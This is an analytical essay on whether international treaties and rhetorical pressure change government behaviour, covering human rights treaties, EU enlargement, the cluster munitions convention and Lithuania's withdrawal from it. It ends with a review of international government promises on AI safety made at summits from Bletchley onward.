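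But correcting the scores creates a new difficulty, because two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that researchers who ignore such trends may mistakenly credit treaties with an improvement.

They also point out that a country's scores, like its treaty membership, change little from year to year. If each year's score has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous year's, and the correlation fades steadily as the years get further apart, twenty years of data on one country give about as much information about its average score as two independent observations. A study with thousands of country-years may therefore contain much less information than it seems to, and a researcher who treats every year as independent evidence will find effects that are not there.

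### What happened after governments joined

In one of the first large studies, published in 1999, Linda Camp Keith examined 178 countries from 1976 to 1993. Members of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had better records than non-members in simple comparisons, but the difference disappeared when she accounted for other influences on repression. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui observe that she looked for an effect in the year of ratification, which gives a government almost no time to retrain its police.

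Hathaway's 2002 study covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects, including torture and fair trials. She found that treaty members often had no better records than comparable non-members, and sometimes had worse ones. In 2005, using data for 1976 to 1999, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that governments' practices sometimes got worse after they ratified treaties, but that countries with more links to international civil society tended to behave better. The second finding gives some support to the spiral model, which does not predict that a treaty will achieve much without activists to use it.

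Their 2007 article tested whether repressive governments just needed more time. The table converts some of its estimates into odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that joining the treaty one year earlier made no difference to a country's odds of a worse score on the five-level scale, and a ratio of 2 means that the odds doubled. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| One year after | All states (3,345 country-years) | States that were repressive when they joined (1,998 country-years) |
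|---|---|---|
| Joining the Convention against Torture | 0.99 (0.66 to 1.50) | 0.98 (0.62 to 1.56) |
| Joining the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 1.02 (0.65 to 1.59) | 1.20 (0.73 to 1.96) |
| Civil war | 5.6 (2.8 to 11.0) | 5.1 (2.8 to 9.5) |

The best estimates of the torture convention's effect are almost exactly zero, but the intervals are wide. Among repressive states, the data are compatible with the convention reducing the odds of a worse score by 38 per cent, which would be a large effect for a treaty with no penalties, or raising them by 56 per cent. Civil war, by contrast, clearly makes scores much worse. This fits the cases of Turkey, Colombia and Israel, and supports adding violent conflict to the model's list of conditions.

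Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui then repeated the test with longer delays, up to fifteen years, and again found no systematic effect. They estimated that a state at level 5 when it joined had about a 50 per cent chance of moving to a better level, whether or not it had ratified either treaty. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that promises slowly trap the worst governments. The evidence is weaker for the long run, because the data stop in 2003 and only the small group of governments that had joined the torture convention by 1988 could contribute to its fifteen-year estimate. That group included Egypt and Tunisia, which both tortured people for decades after joining.

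The two scholars also acknowledge that treaties may have prevented some governments from getting even worse. If so, a government that would have gone from level 4 to level 5 without the treaty keeps its score of 4.

Among all states, the effect of joining the covenant depended on how democratic a country was, measured from −10 for the most autocratic to +10 for the most democratic. The 2007 estimates imply that joining cut the odds of a worse score by about half in a full democracy and roughly doubled them in a full autocracy. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui looked only at states that were repressive when they joined, this pattern was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that democracy does not help where reform is most needed. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimate for repressive states pointed in the same direction, was nearly two-thirds as large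 as the estimate for all states, and came from a smaller sample.

Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* provides the most important evidence that treaty promises can improve states' behaviour. She found that joining the torture convention was associated with less torture mainly in transitional countries, where her argument about mobilisation predicts the largest effect.

Her result is easier to reconcile with *Justice Lost!* than that article's title suggests. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui pooled North Korea, which joined the covenant in 1981, with unstable governments that were about to liberalise or fall, so a benefit confined to the unstable governments could disappear in the average. A country's democracy score in a given year is also a poor guide to whether its regime is changing. A military government in its last year may have the same score as one in its first year, but only the government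 in its last year has an opposition that expects to win.

### Why torturers sign

Governments choose which treaties to join, so researchers cannot assign treaties at random as they would a medicine in a trial. A government's reasons for joining may also affect how it treats prisoners. A new democracy may join a treaty because it has already decided to stop torturing people, which makes the treaty look effective. This selection effect can also make a treaty look harmful.

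In a 2008 article, James Vreeland found that dictatorships with more than one political party were more likely to join the torture convention, and also more likely to torture. In a dictatorship without parties, most people are too frightened to do anything that the government would torture them for. Where the ruler tolerates other parties, more people defy the government, so the police torture more of them. Those parties can also press the ruler for concessions, and signing a treaty is an easy one to make.

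Here are some invented numbers for 100 dictatorships. Signing has no effect at all on torture in this example.

| Dictatorships | Number | Signed | Signers that torture | Non-signers that torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With several parties | 50 | 30 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Without parties | 50 | 10 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 40 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |

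A researcher who ignored political parties would find signers 17 percentage points more likely to torture, and might blame the treaty. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) report a similar pattern in real data: autocracies with a history of violations are more likely to sign and ratify human rights agreements, and joining has at best a small effect on their later behaviour.

Vreeland's finding supports the spiral model's idea that rulers sign treaties as a tactical concession. The pressure on them seems to come from inside the country, as Nielsen and Simmons also suspected. But the finding also means that the governments most likely to make this concession already have an organised opposition. If their behaviour later improves, the opposition may be the cause, whether or not it has a treaty to cite.

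Researchers have tried several ways to correct for selection bias. The simplest is to control for differences they can measure, such as wealth, population and war. In 2013, Yonatan Lupu used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, then compared joiners with non-joiners that had been about equally willing. He estimated that the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but found no clear effect from the torture convention or the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. One possible reason is that a government can let women own property or stand for office without endangering its hold on power, whereas some governments depend on torture to survive.

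Simmons looked for instruments, which are factors that influence whether a government ratifies a treaty against torture but have no other connection to torture. One was having a common law system, because common law countries are slower to ratify. If those countries also tortured more, the treaty would be the likely explanation. However, the independent judges who make these governments cautious about ratifying may also restrain the police, with or without a treaty. Neighbours' ratifications, another instrument, have a similar weakness, because a wave of democracy could lead a whole region both to ratify and to stop torturing. No statistical test can fully rule out such connections, so trust in the result depends on how plausible readers find the instrument.

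### Treaties that encourage protest

Some researchers think the usual studies measure the wrong outcome. In *Contentious Compliance*, Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter treat repression and dissent as responses to each other. *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* (Entman 2019) reports Ritter's conclusion that treaties work, and work best against the most repressive governments. This is nearly the opposite of what Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found.

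Counting protests as well as violence could explain part of the conflict between the findings. Suppose that before a government joins a treaty, its people hold 100 protests and the police attack 40 of them. After it joins, people feel safer and hold 200 protests, of which the police attack 60. Monitors record 50 per cent more violence, even though the chance that the police attack a given protest has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent.

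In the spiral model, a concession works in much the same way, with the opposition growing faster than the government can intimidate it. Worse scores after ratification might therefore be a sign of progress. Supporters of treaties should be careful with that argument, because it could excuse almost any result. It needs separate evidence that protest increased and that the risk to each protester fell. Otherwise a government that only became more violent would count as a success. Even with that evidence, the people in the twenty additional crowds that the police attacked may not agree that things have improved.

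### Criticism from abroad

Under the spiral model, ratification should make criticism more effective, since a critic can quote the treaty back at the government. Ann Marie Clark tested this in her chapter of the 2013 volume and found that, after criticism by the UN Commission on Human Rights, governments that had ratified the relevant treaty were more likely to improve than those that had not. Of all the statistical results, this comes closest to showing entrapment, because it compares how governments that had and had not made the promise responded to the same kind of pressure. Ratifiers may still have differed in other ways. In particular, a government that cares what the UN thinks is probably more likely both to ratify and to respond to criticism.

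Hafner-Burton's 2008 study of 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 measured criticism by governments at the UN, by Amnesty International and by the Western press. Criticised governments often improved political rights afterwards, for example by holding elections. They seldom stopped political killings and torture, and some became more violent. One explanation is that a government can announce an election more easily than it can control its police. Another is that some rulers use violence to make sure they win the elections that foreign pressure has forced them to hold.

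A ruler who makes concessions on elections but has opponents beaten before polling day has made a tactical concession, which the spiral model treats as a stage on the way to compliance. Hafner-Burton's evidence suggests that it can also be a stable arrangement, in which the ruler holds the election that foreign critics want and stays in power. Researchers who use a single overall score for human rights could miss this trade-off, because the better elections and the additional beatings could cancel out.

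What critics say may also matter. *For better or worse* (2021) examines the torture convention and finds better protection where governments received both criticism and praise. It suggests that the combination helps officials understand how to carry out their obligations and what to improve. If so, criticism is partly a form of capacity-building, although governments that deserve some praise may already have been making an effort.

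Selection bias is at least as big a problem in studies of criticism as in studies of treaties. Critics concentrate on the worst governments, which are the hardest to change, so criticism tends to look ineffective. Critics also tend to react when abuses are at a peak, and violence usually falls somewhat after a peak anyway, which makes criticism look effective. It is difficult to say which bias is larger.

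Governments may also behave better because they expect criticism, leaving nothing to criticise. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that this threat does more good than the criticism itself. It measures the threat by how much information monitors produce about a country, because campaigners need that information to shame a government. In a hypothetical group of sixty governments that want to crush a protest movement, forty hold back because they know that journalists are watching. The other twenty go ahead and face foreign criticism, and two of them then stop. A study of the criticised governments would report a success rate of 10 per cent, although publicity had restrained forty-two of the sixty.

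If the threat of criticism is what matters, anything that makes criticism less likely is a concern for campaigners. Huikuri, Scherzinger and Steinert expect that the United States' departure from the UN Human Rights Council in 2018 led to less shaming in the Council's resolutions, as China gained influence there. A government that sees fewer critical resolutions may reasonably conclude that it can get away with more abuses, even if it was never the target of one of those resolutions.

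### Testing a chain of events one link at a time

In *From ratification to compliance* (2013), Simmons compared the spiral model with the statistical research of the previous decade. She could check parts of the model this way, but nobody has run a statistical test of the whole sequence, and such a test may not be possible.

The studies rarely measure what the model describes. They code ratification as 0 or 1, but in the model ratification can be a tactical concession by one government and a sign of prescriptive status in another. To measure transnational networks, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui used the number of non-governmental organisations registered in each country. This count is a rough measure of civil society, but it gives a chess federation the same weight as a group that visits prisons.

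A chain of events can also work quite often and still produce a small average effect. Suppose a treaty leads to new mobilisation in half of the countries that join it. In half of those, the movement becomes strong enough to put the government under serious pressure, and 40 per cent of the governments under pressure reform enough to improve by one level on the Political Terror Scale. The treaty has worked in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 per cent of countries, so the average improvement is a tenth of a level.

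That would be very hard to detect. If countries' scores also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of one level, a researcher who wanted an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² = 1,568

countries that joined and another 1,568 that did not. The UN has 193 members. Following the same countries for many years helps less than one would hope, for the reason that Chilton and Posner give. So the null results rule out a treaty that reliably transforms repressive governments, but they cannot distinguish a treaty that does nothing from one that helps to transform a tenth of them. In a country of fifty million people, a tenth is not a small thing to miss.

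This is a good reason to study individual links, as Clark did and some recent work does. Rachel Schoner's *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (2024) examines the effect of complaints that individuals bring to the UN's treaty committees. A complaint is closer than a ratification to what the model describes, because someone is invoking the state's promise. *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025) examines whether criticism in China can reduce public support for a government that ignores an international court. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) returns to measurement and the difference between abuses that observers can see and those that governments hide.

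These studies do not settle the older disagreement about whether joining a treaty reduces torture. Hidden abuses may be the most important of the three subjects for that question, because a treaty could raise or lower the recorded figures. A government's record will look worse for a while if it lets inspectors into its prisons, but better if it responds to a treaty by moving its interrogations to unmarked buildings.

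No scale of torture records the order of events, and better scores would not change that. To test the order, a researcher would need to know what year a government stopped calling foreign criticism interference, when it began to make excuses, and whether its promises came before or after the opposition grew. Much of this information has to come from what governments said at the time, including their reports to the treaty committees.

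## Evidence from what governments say in negotiations and treaty reports

In her 2013 review of the spiral model, Simmons observed that nobody had shown quantitatively that concessions lead governments to talk differently, or that the new talk leads to better conduct, and entrapment depends on both steps. Researchers have since made some progress by coding what governments write in their reports to treaty committees. Others have followed a single negotiation closely enough to see whether a government gave way after critics quoted its own words. The best-known study of this second kind predates Simmons's review and examines the enlargement of the European Union. That dispute was not over human rights abuses, but several governments badly wanted to get out of a promise.

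### How reluctant governments came to accept eastern enlargement

After 1989 the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe asked to join the European Community, which became the European Union (EU). In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig asked why its members agreed. Of the twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland expected to lose subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that enlargement would shift power towards Germany. Forecasts suggested that the Community's budget would have to grow by 20 to 67 per cent if its spending policies stayed the same.

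The applicants could not force the EU to admit them. Most of them did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, while they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of the average member's external trade. In 1991 they got association agreements that opened some markets without promising membership, as one would expect from their bargaining position. Even then, France vetoed a concession on beef, Portugal blocked freer trade in textiles and Spain held up the agreement on steel.

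Over the next few years, however, the reluctant governments gave up more and more ground on membership.

| Year | What the members accepted |
|---|---|
| 1989 | A declaration that their aim was still to overcome the divisions of Europe |
| 1991 | Agreements that recognised membership as the applicants' goal, but not the Community's |
| 1992 | A European Commission report, attached to their summit conclusions, that treated eastern membership almost as settled |
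| 1993 | A promise that associated countries would become members if they met certain conditions |
| 1995 | A request that the Commission speed up its assessment of the applicants |
| 1998 | Negotiations with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia |

Schimmelfennig attributes this to rhetorical action, the same strategic use of norms that Anaya saw in Mexico's government. The Community's founding treaty let any European state apply, and Western leaders had said throughout the Cold War that they regretted the division of the continent. They did not have to act on the treaty's offer or their own statements while the Soviet Union kept the eastern countries out. Once it stopped, supporters of enlargement could quote both. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, complained in 1991 about governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed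 trade concessions on Monday.

French President François Mitterrand felt the pressure, according to the memoirs of his adviser Hubert Védrine. He found it morally awkward to keep resisting, so in 1991 France promised Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland its support in bilateral treaties, but continued to obstruct any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister then announced that he trusted the French president's word, which made breaking it more embarrassing for Mitterrand.

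Opponents of enlargement had a respectable counterargument, that admitting new members would make it harder to deepen cooperation among the existing ones. This worked against Britain, whose Conservative government hoped for that result, but was much less effective against Germany and the Commission, which wanted both enlargement and deeper cooperation. When Belgium, France and Italy demanded institutional reform before enlargement in 1997, they took care to say that they weren't trying to block it.

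Schimmelfennig worked mostly from public sources such as summit conclusions, speeches and a daily news bulletin on European affairs, supplemented by memoirs and an interview with a Commission official. He argues that researchers can study rhetoric without knowing what politicians privately believed, since insincere arguments can also have consequences. But he concedes that he has no direct evidence that the reluctant governments acted out of fear for their reputations. He infers entrapment mainly from these governments' silence, which may also mean that they had no strong objection.

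Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova proposed in 2003 that this is roughly what happened. In their view, enlargement served the existing members' long-term economic and political interests at modest cost, and the wars in Yugoslavia had shown what instability nearby could do. This explanation fits the final terms well. Farmers in the eight eastern countries that joined in 2004 at first received only a quarter of the direct payments that western farmers got, and old members could restrict eastern workers for up to seven years. It explains less well why the opponents conceded the principle before anyone had settled who would pay. Each account may be right about a different part of the process, with norms explaining the decision to enlarge and bargaining power explaining how much the newcomers got.

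### Britain and the ban on cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and kill civilians later. Margarita Petrova's *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016) examines how Britain, which had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, went from resisting a ban to championing one in about eighteen months.

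In November 2006 Britain wanted to keep discussing cluster munitions in an older UN forum, where the United States and Russia took part and any state could block a decision. Norway invited willing governments to negotiate separately. A leaked letter by Hilary Benn, Britain's international development secretary, showed that the cabinet disagreed about what to do. In February 2007 Britain joined forty-five other governments in the Oslo Declaration, which promised a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

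The wording allowed Britain to argue that some of its weapons were acceptable. A month later it withdrew two older types and kept two others. One of those it kept was an artillery shell whose bomblets, called M85s, are designed to destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact. The other was a helicopter rocket carrying nine submunitions. Officials had listed the rocket as a cluster munition in 2006, but in 2007 they said it wasn't one.

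Campaigners could now test the British government's factual claim that the M85 bomblet was reliable. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, and in December 2007 researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears explosives, published their findings from the ground. About 10 per cent of the self-destructing bomblets had failed, compared with about 1 per cent in the kind of test manufacturers use. Ministers had defended the M85 on the grounds that it was reliable, so they could not easily dismiss these findings.

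The negotiators also drafted the treaty to cover cluster munitions in general, so a government that wanted to keep a particular weapon now had to explain why the treaty should exclude it. On 28 May 2008, during the final conference in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. The conference adopted the treaty two days later. Britain ratified it in 2010 and finished destroying its stockpile in 2013.

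Petrova's title names two processes, entrapment and enticement. Entrapment made Britain's old position hard to defend, and enticement offered it credit for helping to lead a humanitarian campaign. The public record is unusually detailed because British ministers answered questions in Parliament, so a reader can follow how the government classified a single rocket from one year to the next.

Britain may have changed its position for other reasons. Brown had replaced Tony Blair in June 2007 and may simply have wanted a different policy. Several retired British commanders publicly supported a ban, which suggests that the weapons had lost some of their military value. Britain also secured an article that lets its forces operate alongside allies outside the treaty, above all the United States. Without that article, Britain would have given up much more by joining, and the argument about bomblets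 might not have been enough. Still, a change of prime minister doesn't explain why the government first gave up the weapons it could not defend and kept those it could still argue for.

Bower finds a similar process in American policy on anti-personnel landmines, which a 1997 treaty bans. The United States never joined the treaty, but over twenty-five years campaigners and American politicians drew successive administrations into arguing about the harm mines do to civilians. In 2014 President Barack Obama announced that the country would follow the ban except on the Korean peninsula. President Trump cancelled this policy in 2020. President Biden largely restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Each president could change the policy on his own because the United States had made no treaty commitment.

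### What governments write in their treaty reports

States that join a human rights treaty have to keep reporting on themselves after the negotiations end. The drafters of the Convention against Torture disagreed about how much this would achieve. In the early 1980s some governments wanted a strong committee because, they said, "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful". Others resisted, and the convention ended up relying mainly on self-reporting.

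Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, examined governments' treaty reports across treaties, countries and years. They found that the reports had become more thorough, more candid and more relevant to what each treaty requires. Activists increasingly submitted "shadow reports", which give the committee an account to compare with the government's, and more of these came from local groups. Local newspapers also covered the reviews, so a government's answers in Geneva reached people at home who could use them.

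Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter*, tested whether such reports affect governments' conduct, using data on state reports to the Committee against Torture. They found less widespread torture and inhumane treatment where governments had gone through more of the committee's reviews. Their 2018 study found a similar relationship between repeated reviews and women's rights. In both studies the benefit accumulates over repeated reviews, so a single report is unlikely to have much effect.

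This research comes closer than any earlier work to the numbers Simmons asked for. It shows that what governments say changes over the years and that repeated reporting is associated with better conduct. It does not show that the governments whose reports became more candid improved as a result. The 2020 article describes four processes: officials absorb the norm, ministries learn how to collect information and fix problems, people at home mobilise, and the committees' decisions shape the law. It offers no causal tests of them.

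As in the studies of ratification, selection is an alternative explanation, since governments that treat their citizens better may also report more often. Creamer and Simmons partly answer this by noting that reporting states start out no better at respecting rights than other states. But a later change in government could still lead to both reporting and improvement. For example, a government with a new reforming justice minister might file its overdue report and also discipline its police. The statistical techniques in the 2019 study reduce this problem, but no analysis of voluntary reporting can remove it completely.

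Besides exposing states to shame, reporting can help those who report learn about their own conduct. Creamer and Simmons give the example of a 2010 American law that required companies to disclose whether their minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. In the first reports, companies typically wrote that they couldn't tell. Some then began tracing their suppliers, and auditors learned to certify mines. Similarly, a ministry that has to tell a UN committee how many people died in custody may discover that nobody has been counting, and start doing so. This could improve prison conditions even if nobody has trapped the government into improving them.

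### Changing the argument instead of the conduct

A government can also change its position again when its earlier statements become embarrassing. Dixon, in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (2017), describes governments that use a norm's content to resist pressure or downplay a violation, without either obeying the norm or rejecting it. She distinguishes four forms of this: norm disregard, norm avoidance, norm interpretation and norm signalling.

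Turkey's long dispute over the mass killing of Armenians in the First World War, the subject of a book by Dixon, can illustrate these four responses. Officials can disregard the norm against genocide by not mentioning it, or avoid it by calling the deportations a wartime relocation, so that the norm seems not to apply. They can interpret it by pointing out that genocide legally requires intent to destroy a group, then denying that intent. Or they can signal support by condemning genocide in general while admitting nothing about this case. A researcher who counted references to the norm would find more of them as officials moved from disregarding it to signaling support, and might mistake the increase for progress.

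China has used this approach to influence the norm itself. At a UN summit in 2005 it accepted the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states may act through the UN when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Courtney Fung, in *Rhetorical adaptation, normative resistance and international order-making* (2020), argues that China worked older ideas of sovereignty into the principle while avoiding the charge of obstruction. It could oppose a particular intervention in the norm's own terms, by disputing how to protect civilians properly. The entrapment argument assumes that critics set the standard a government has to meet, but in this case a powerful government was helping to write it.

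Evasion is even harder to spot, because the government does obey the law. In *Evading international law* (2017), Zoltán Búzás uses the term for conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. He calls it a false positive because it looks like compliance. In a later article, *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?* (2018), he argues that evasion is possible because treaty drafting turns social norms into legal text imperfectly, so a government can violate the norm without breaking the law.

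One of the main cases in Búzás's book *Evading International Norms* is France's expulsion of Roma immigrants from 2007 to 2017. Many were citizens of Romania or Bulgaria and so had a right to move within the EU, but EU law lets a member state remove other members' citizens who stay for more than three months without enough money to live on. In August 2010 the French interior ministry told its local officials to clear illegal camps, "as a priority those of the Roma". The order leaked, critics cited the norm against racial discrimination, and the European Commission threatened legal action. The ministry then issued a new order that didn't mention Roma, and France promised to write EU safeguards into its own law. The Commission dropped the matter, but the expulsions continued.

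Búzás's other case, the Czech practice of sending Roma children to schools for pupils with mild mental disabilities, fits less well because the government broke the law as well as the norm. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the practice was unlawful discrimination. Evidence before the court suggested that a Roma child in Ostrava was about twenty-seven times as likely as another child to attend such a school. By the time of the ruling, the government had abolished these "special schools" and given many of them a new name, but large numbers of Roma children stayed in them. The renaming was certainly an attempt to appear to comply.

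Rich countries treat refugees in a similar way. ASCL's *Hyper-legalism and Obfuscation* describes governments that read refugee law with excessive formality to exploit its gaps, for instance by disputing whether an asylum seeker has reached their territory. These governments have a strong reason to sound respectful of the treaty, because their defence depends on its text.

These findings make the coded reports harder to interpret. A government that was learning to comply would write longer, franker reports that cite the right articles, but a government that merely had better lawyers might write quite similar ones. Shadow reports by local groups help to tell the two apart, since these groups know whether a special school has closed or only been renamed.

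### When words seem to bind

Both negotiations suggest that governments find it hardest to go back on a promise when it is specific enough that people can tell if it has been broken, the government and its critics share an audience whose opinion the government values, and some opponent has the standing and the information to quote the promise back.

| Case | Specific promise | Shared audience | Opponent able to quote it | Result |
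|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enlargement | Vague at first, specific from 1993 | Other members and the applicants | Applicants, Germany, the Commission | Members kept the promise |
| British cluster munitions | Fairly specific from 2007 | Parliament and negotiating partners | Campaigners with field data | Britain gave up the weapons |
| French expulsions of Roma | General ban on discrimination | EU institutions | The Commission and activists | France changed the wording |
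| China and the responsibility to protect | Vague | Divided | Western governments, whose own motives China could question | China reshaped the norm |

Schimmelfennig similarly argues that the clearer and more consistent a standard is, the harder it is to argue around. Búzás's work qualifies this, because a precise rule also lets a government see exactly what the rule doesn't cover. The drafters of the cluster munitions treaty dealt with this problem by banning the whole category and making governments argue for exceptions. A list of banned models would have been just as precise but much easier to evade.

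Opponents of enlargement in the 1990s kept quiet because they cared what the other members thought of them. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy "resorted to 'rhetorical action'" when Ukraine applied to join the EU in 2022, five days into Russia's full-scale invasion. Most EU leaders found him hard to refuse, but Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, did not. Orbán left the room in December 2023 so that the others could agree to open negotiations, and in 2025 his government blocked the next step. He opposed Ukraine's membership loudly and seems to have thought this would help him with Hungarian voters. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) still find strong support for Schimmelfennig's theory, but they think that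 populist competitors and the politicisation of such issues limit where it applies.

Campaigners can do more about the third condition than about the others. Delors had the speeches to refer to, and critics of the M85 cluster submunition had walked the fields in Lebanon. But China's talks with European governments were private, so critics had little to quote.

These conditions are still tentative. Like the five from 2013, they come from cases whose outcomes were already known. In the two clear successes, democracies were arguing with friendly states, and no ruler had to give up something he needed to stay in power. The monitoring groups that used the Helsinki accords against Soviet-bloc governments are a harder test, but those governments were also losing Soviet protection by the end.

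### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania ratified the cluster munitions convention in 2011. On 18 July 2024 its parliament voted to leave by 103 votes to 1, and on 6 March 2025 it became the first country to withdraw. Its defence officials argued that Russia was using the weapons in Ukraine and that Lithuania could not safely rule out any effective means of defending itself.

All three conditions held to a fair degree. Lithuania had promised never to use, produce or acquire a clearly defined class of weapon. It belonged to the EU and NATO, most of whose members had made the same promise. Humanitarian organisations and other parties to the treaty quoted the promise and urged Lithuania to stay, but this had no visible effect on the vote.

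A Lithuanian minister could reasonably expect that leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions would draw little criticism from the governments Lithuania most needed. When the United States announced in July 2023 that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine, other governments and private organisations criticised the decision, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023) describes the criticism as "sometimes indirect". Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his country had joined a convention that discourages the use of these weapons, but he avoided condemning the decision. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland, which also border Russia, had never joined the convention.

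Under the convention's withdrawal clause, a state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that expected to need the weapons during an invasion therefore had to leave in peacetime.

Even Lithuania's withdrawal may show that the treaty had some binding force. Lithuania had no cluster munitions and could have stayed in the treaty while quietly planning to ignore it, or followed France in arguing that the shells it wanted fell outside the definition. Instead it gave notice, explained its reasons and waited the six months. Perhaps its leaders took the obligation seriously enough not to break it. They may also have needed to leave openly to buy the weapons, train with them and let Russia know.

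The change also affected the convention on anti-personnel mines. During 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving it, which no country had done before. These were democracies with independent courts and active campaigners, and most had kept the ban for over a decade. They decided to leave when their governments came to think that keeping the ban might make them lose a war.

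## The record of government promises on AI safety

A government could abandon its promises about AI safety without the parliamentary vote and six months' notice that Lithuania needed to leave the cluster munitions convention. Governments have issued statements at four international summits since November 2023, and American and Chinese presidents have made further promises to each other, but none of these is a treaty. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cover national defence.

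A government can abandon a political statement without telling anyone, so its later actions are the best evidence of whether it meant what it said.

| Promise | How specific | Who can check it | What followed | What weakened or lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Vague | Anyone, but there is little to check | Safety institutes and a scientific report | The United States redirected its institute |
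| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Moderate | The institutes, if companies give access | Tests of some models before release | Testing stayed voluntary |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Fairly specific, with a target date | Anyone | No shared thresholds by the date | The target date passed |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Specific on publishing a safety policy, vague on reporting | Anyone, for published documents | About twelve of twenty companies published policies | Some companies loosened theirs |
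| US and China on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | One clear sentence | Neither government can inspect the other | A US policy law the next month | No regular talks followed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Vague | Anyone, but there is little to check | A foundation for public-interest AI | The United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Vague and voluntary | Anyone, but there is little to check | Voluntary projects | Severe risks got little attention |
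| US and China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Moderate, with a date for talks | The two governments | More talks planned for Shenzhen | Which incidents count was unclear |
| US and China on military AI, November 2026 | Unclear | Nobody outside the two governments | Too early to say | No written text |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and to develop national policies, but accepted that these policies might differ. These commitments were so vague that a government could do almost anything and still claim to have kept them.

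A smaller group, which did not include China, made a firmer commitment the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and recognised the importance of working together on safety tests. Outsiders could at least ask whether the companies were letting anyone test their models. By late April 2024, three of four major developers had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked about mandatory rules, the British government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

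Access then improved. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The companies still decided what to share and when.

The institutes are the most substantial result of the Bletchley summit, but the declaration may not deserve much credit for them. Britain's grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023, and later had a budget of about £66 million a year. The American institute started with up to $10 million from Congress. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. That February Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American one became the Center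 for AI Standards and Innovation and was instructed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Both continued to test models after they were renamed.

Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The United States supported the first full edition but not the second.

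The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced three official documents, listed in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration and an annex on cooperation between safety institutes. Ministers from a larger group signed the third, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help build a biological or chemical weapon. They aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France.

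This was the most specific safety promise that governments made at any of the summits, and they did not keep it. When they met in Paris nine months later, they had not agreed on any thresholds. They did more to keep their promise to cooperate on testing. In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, met in San Francisco to launch a network of institutes. A year later they removed the word "safety" from its name.

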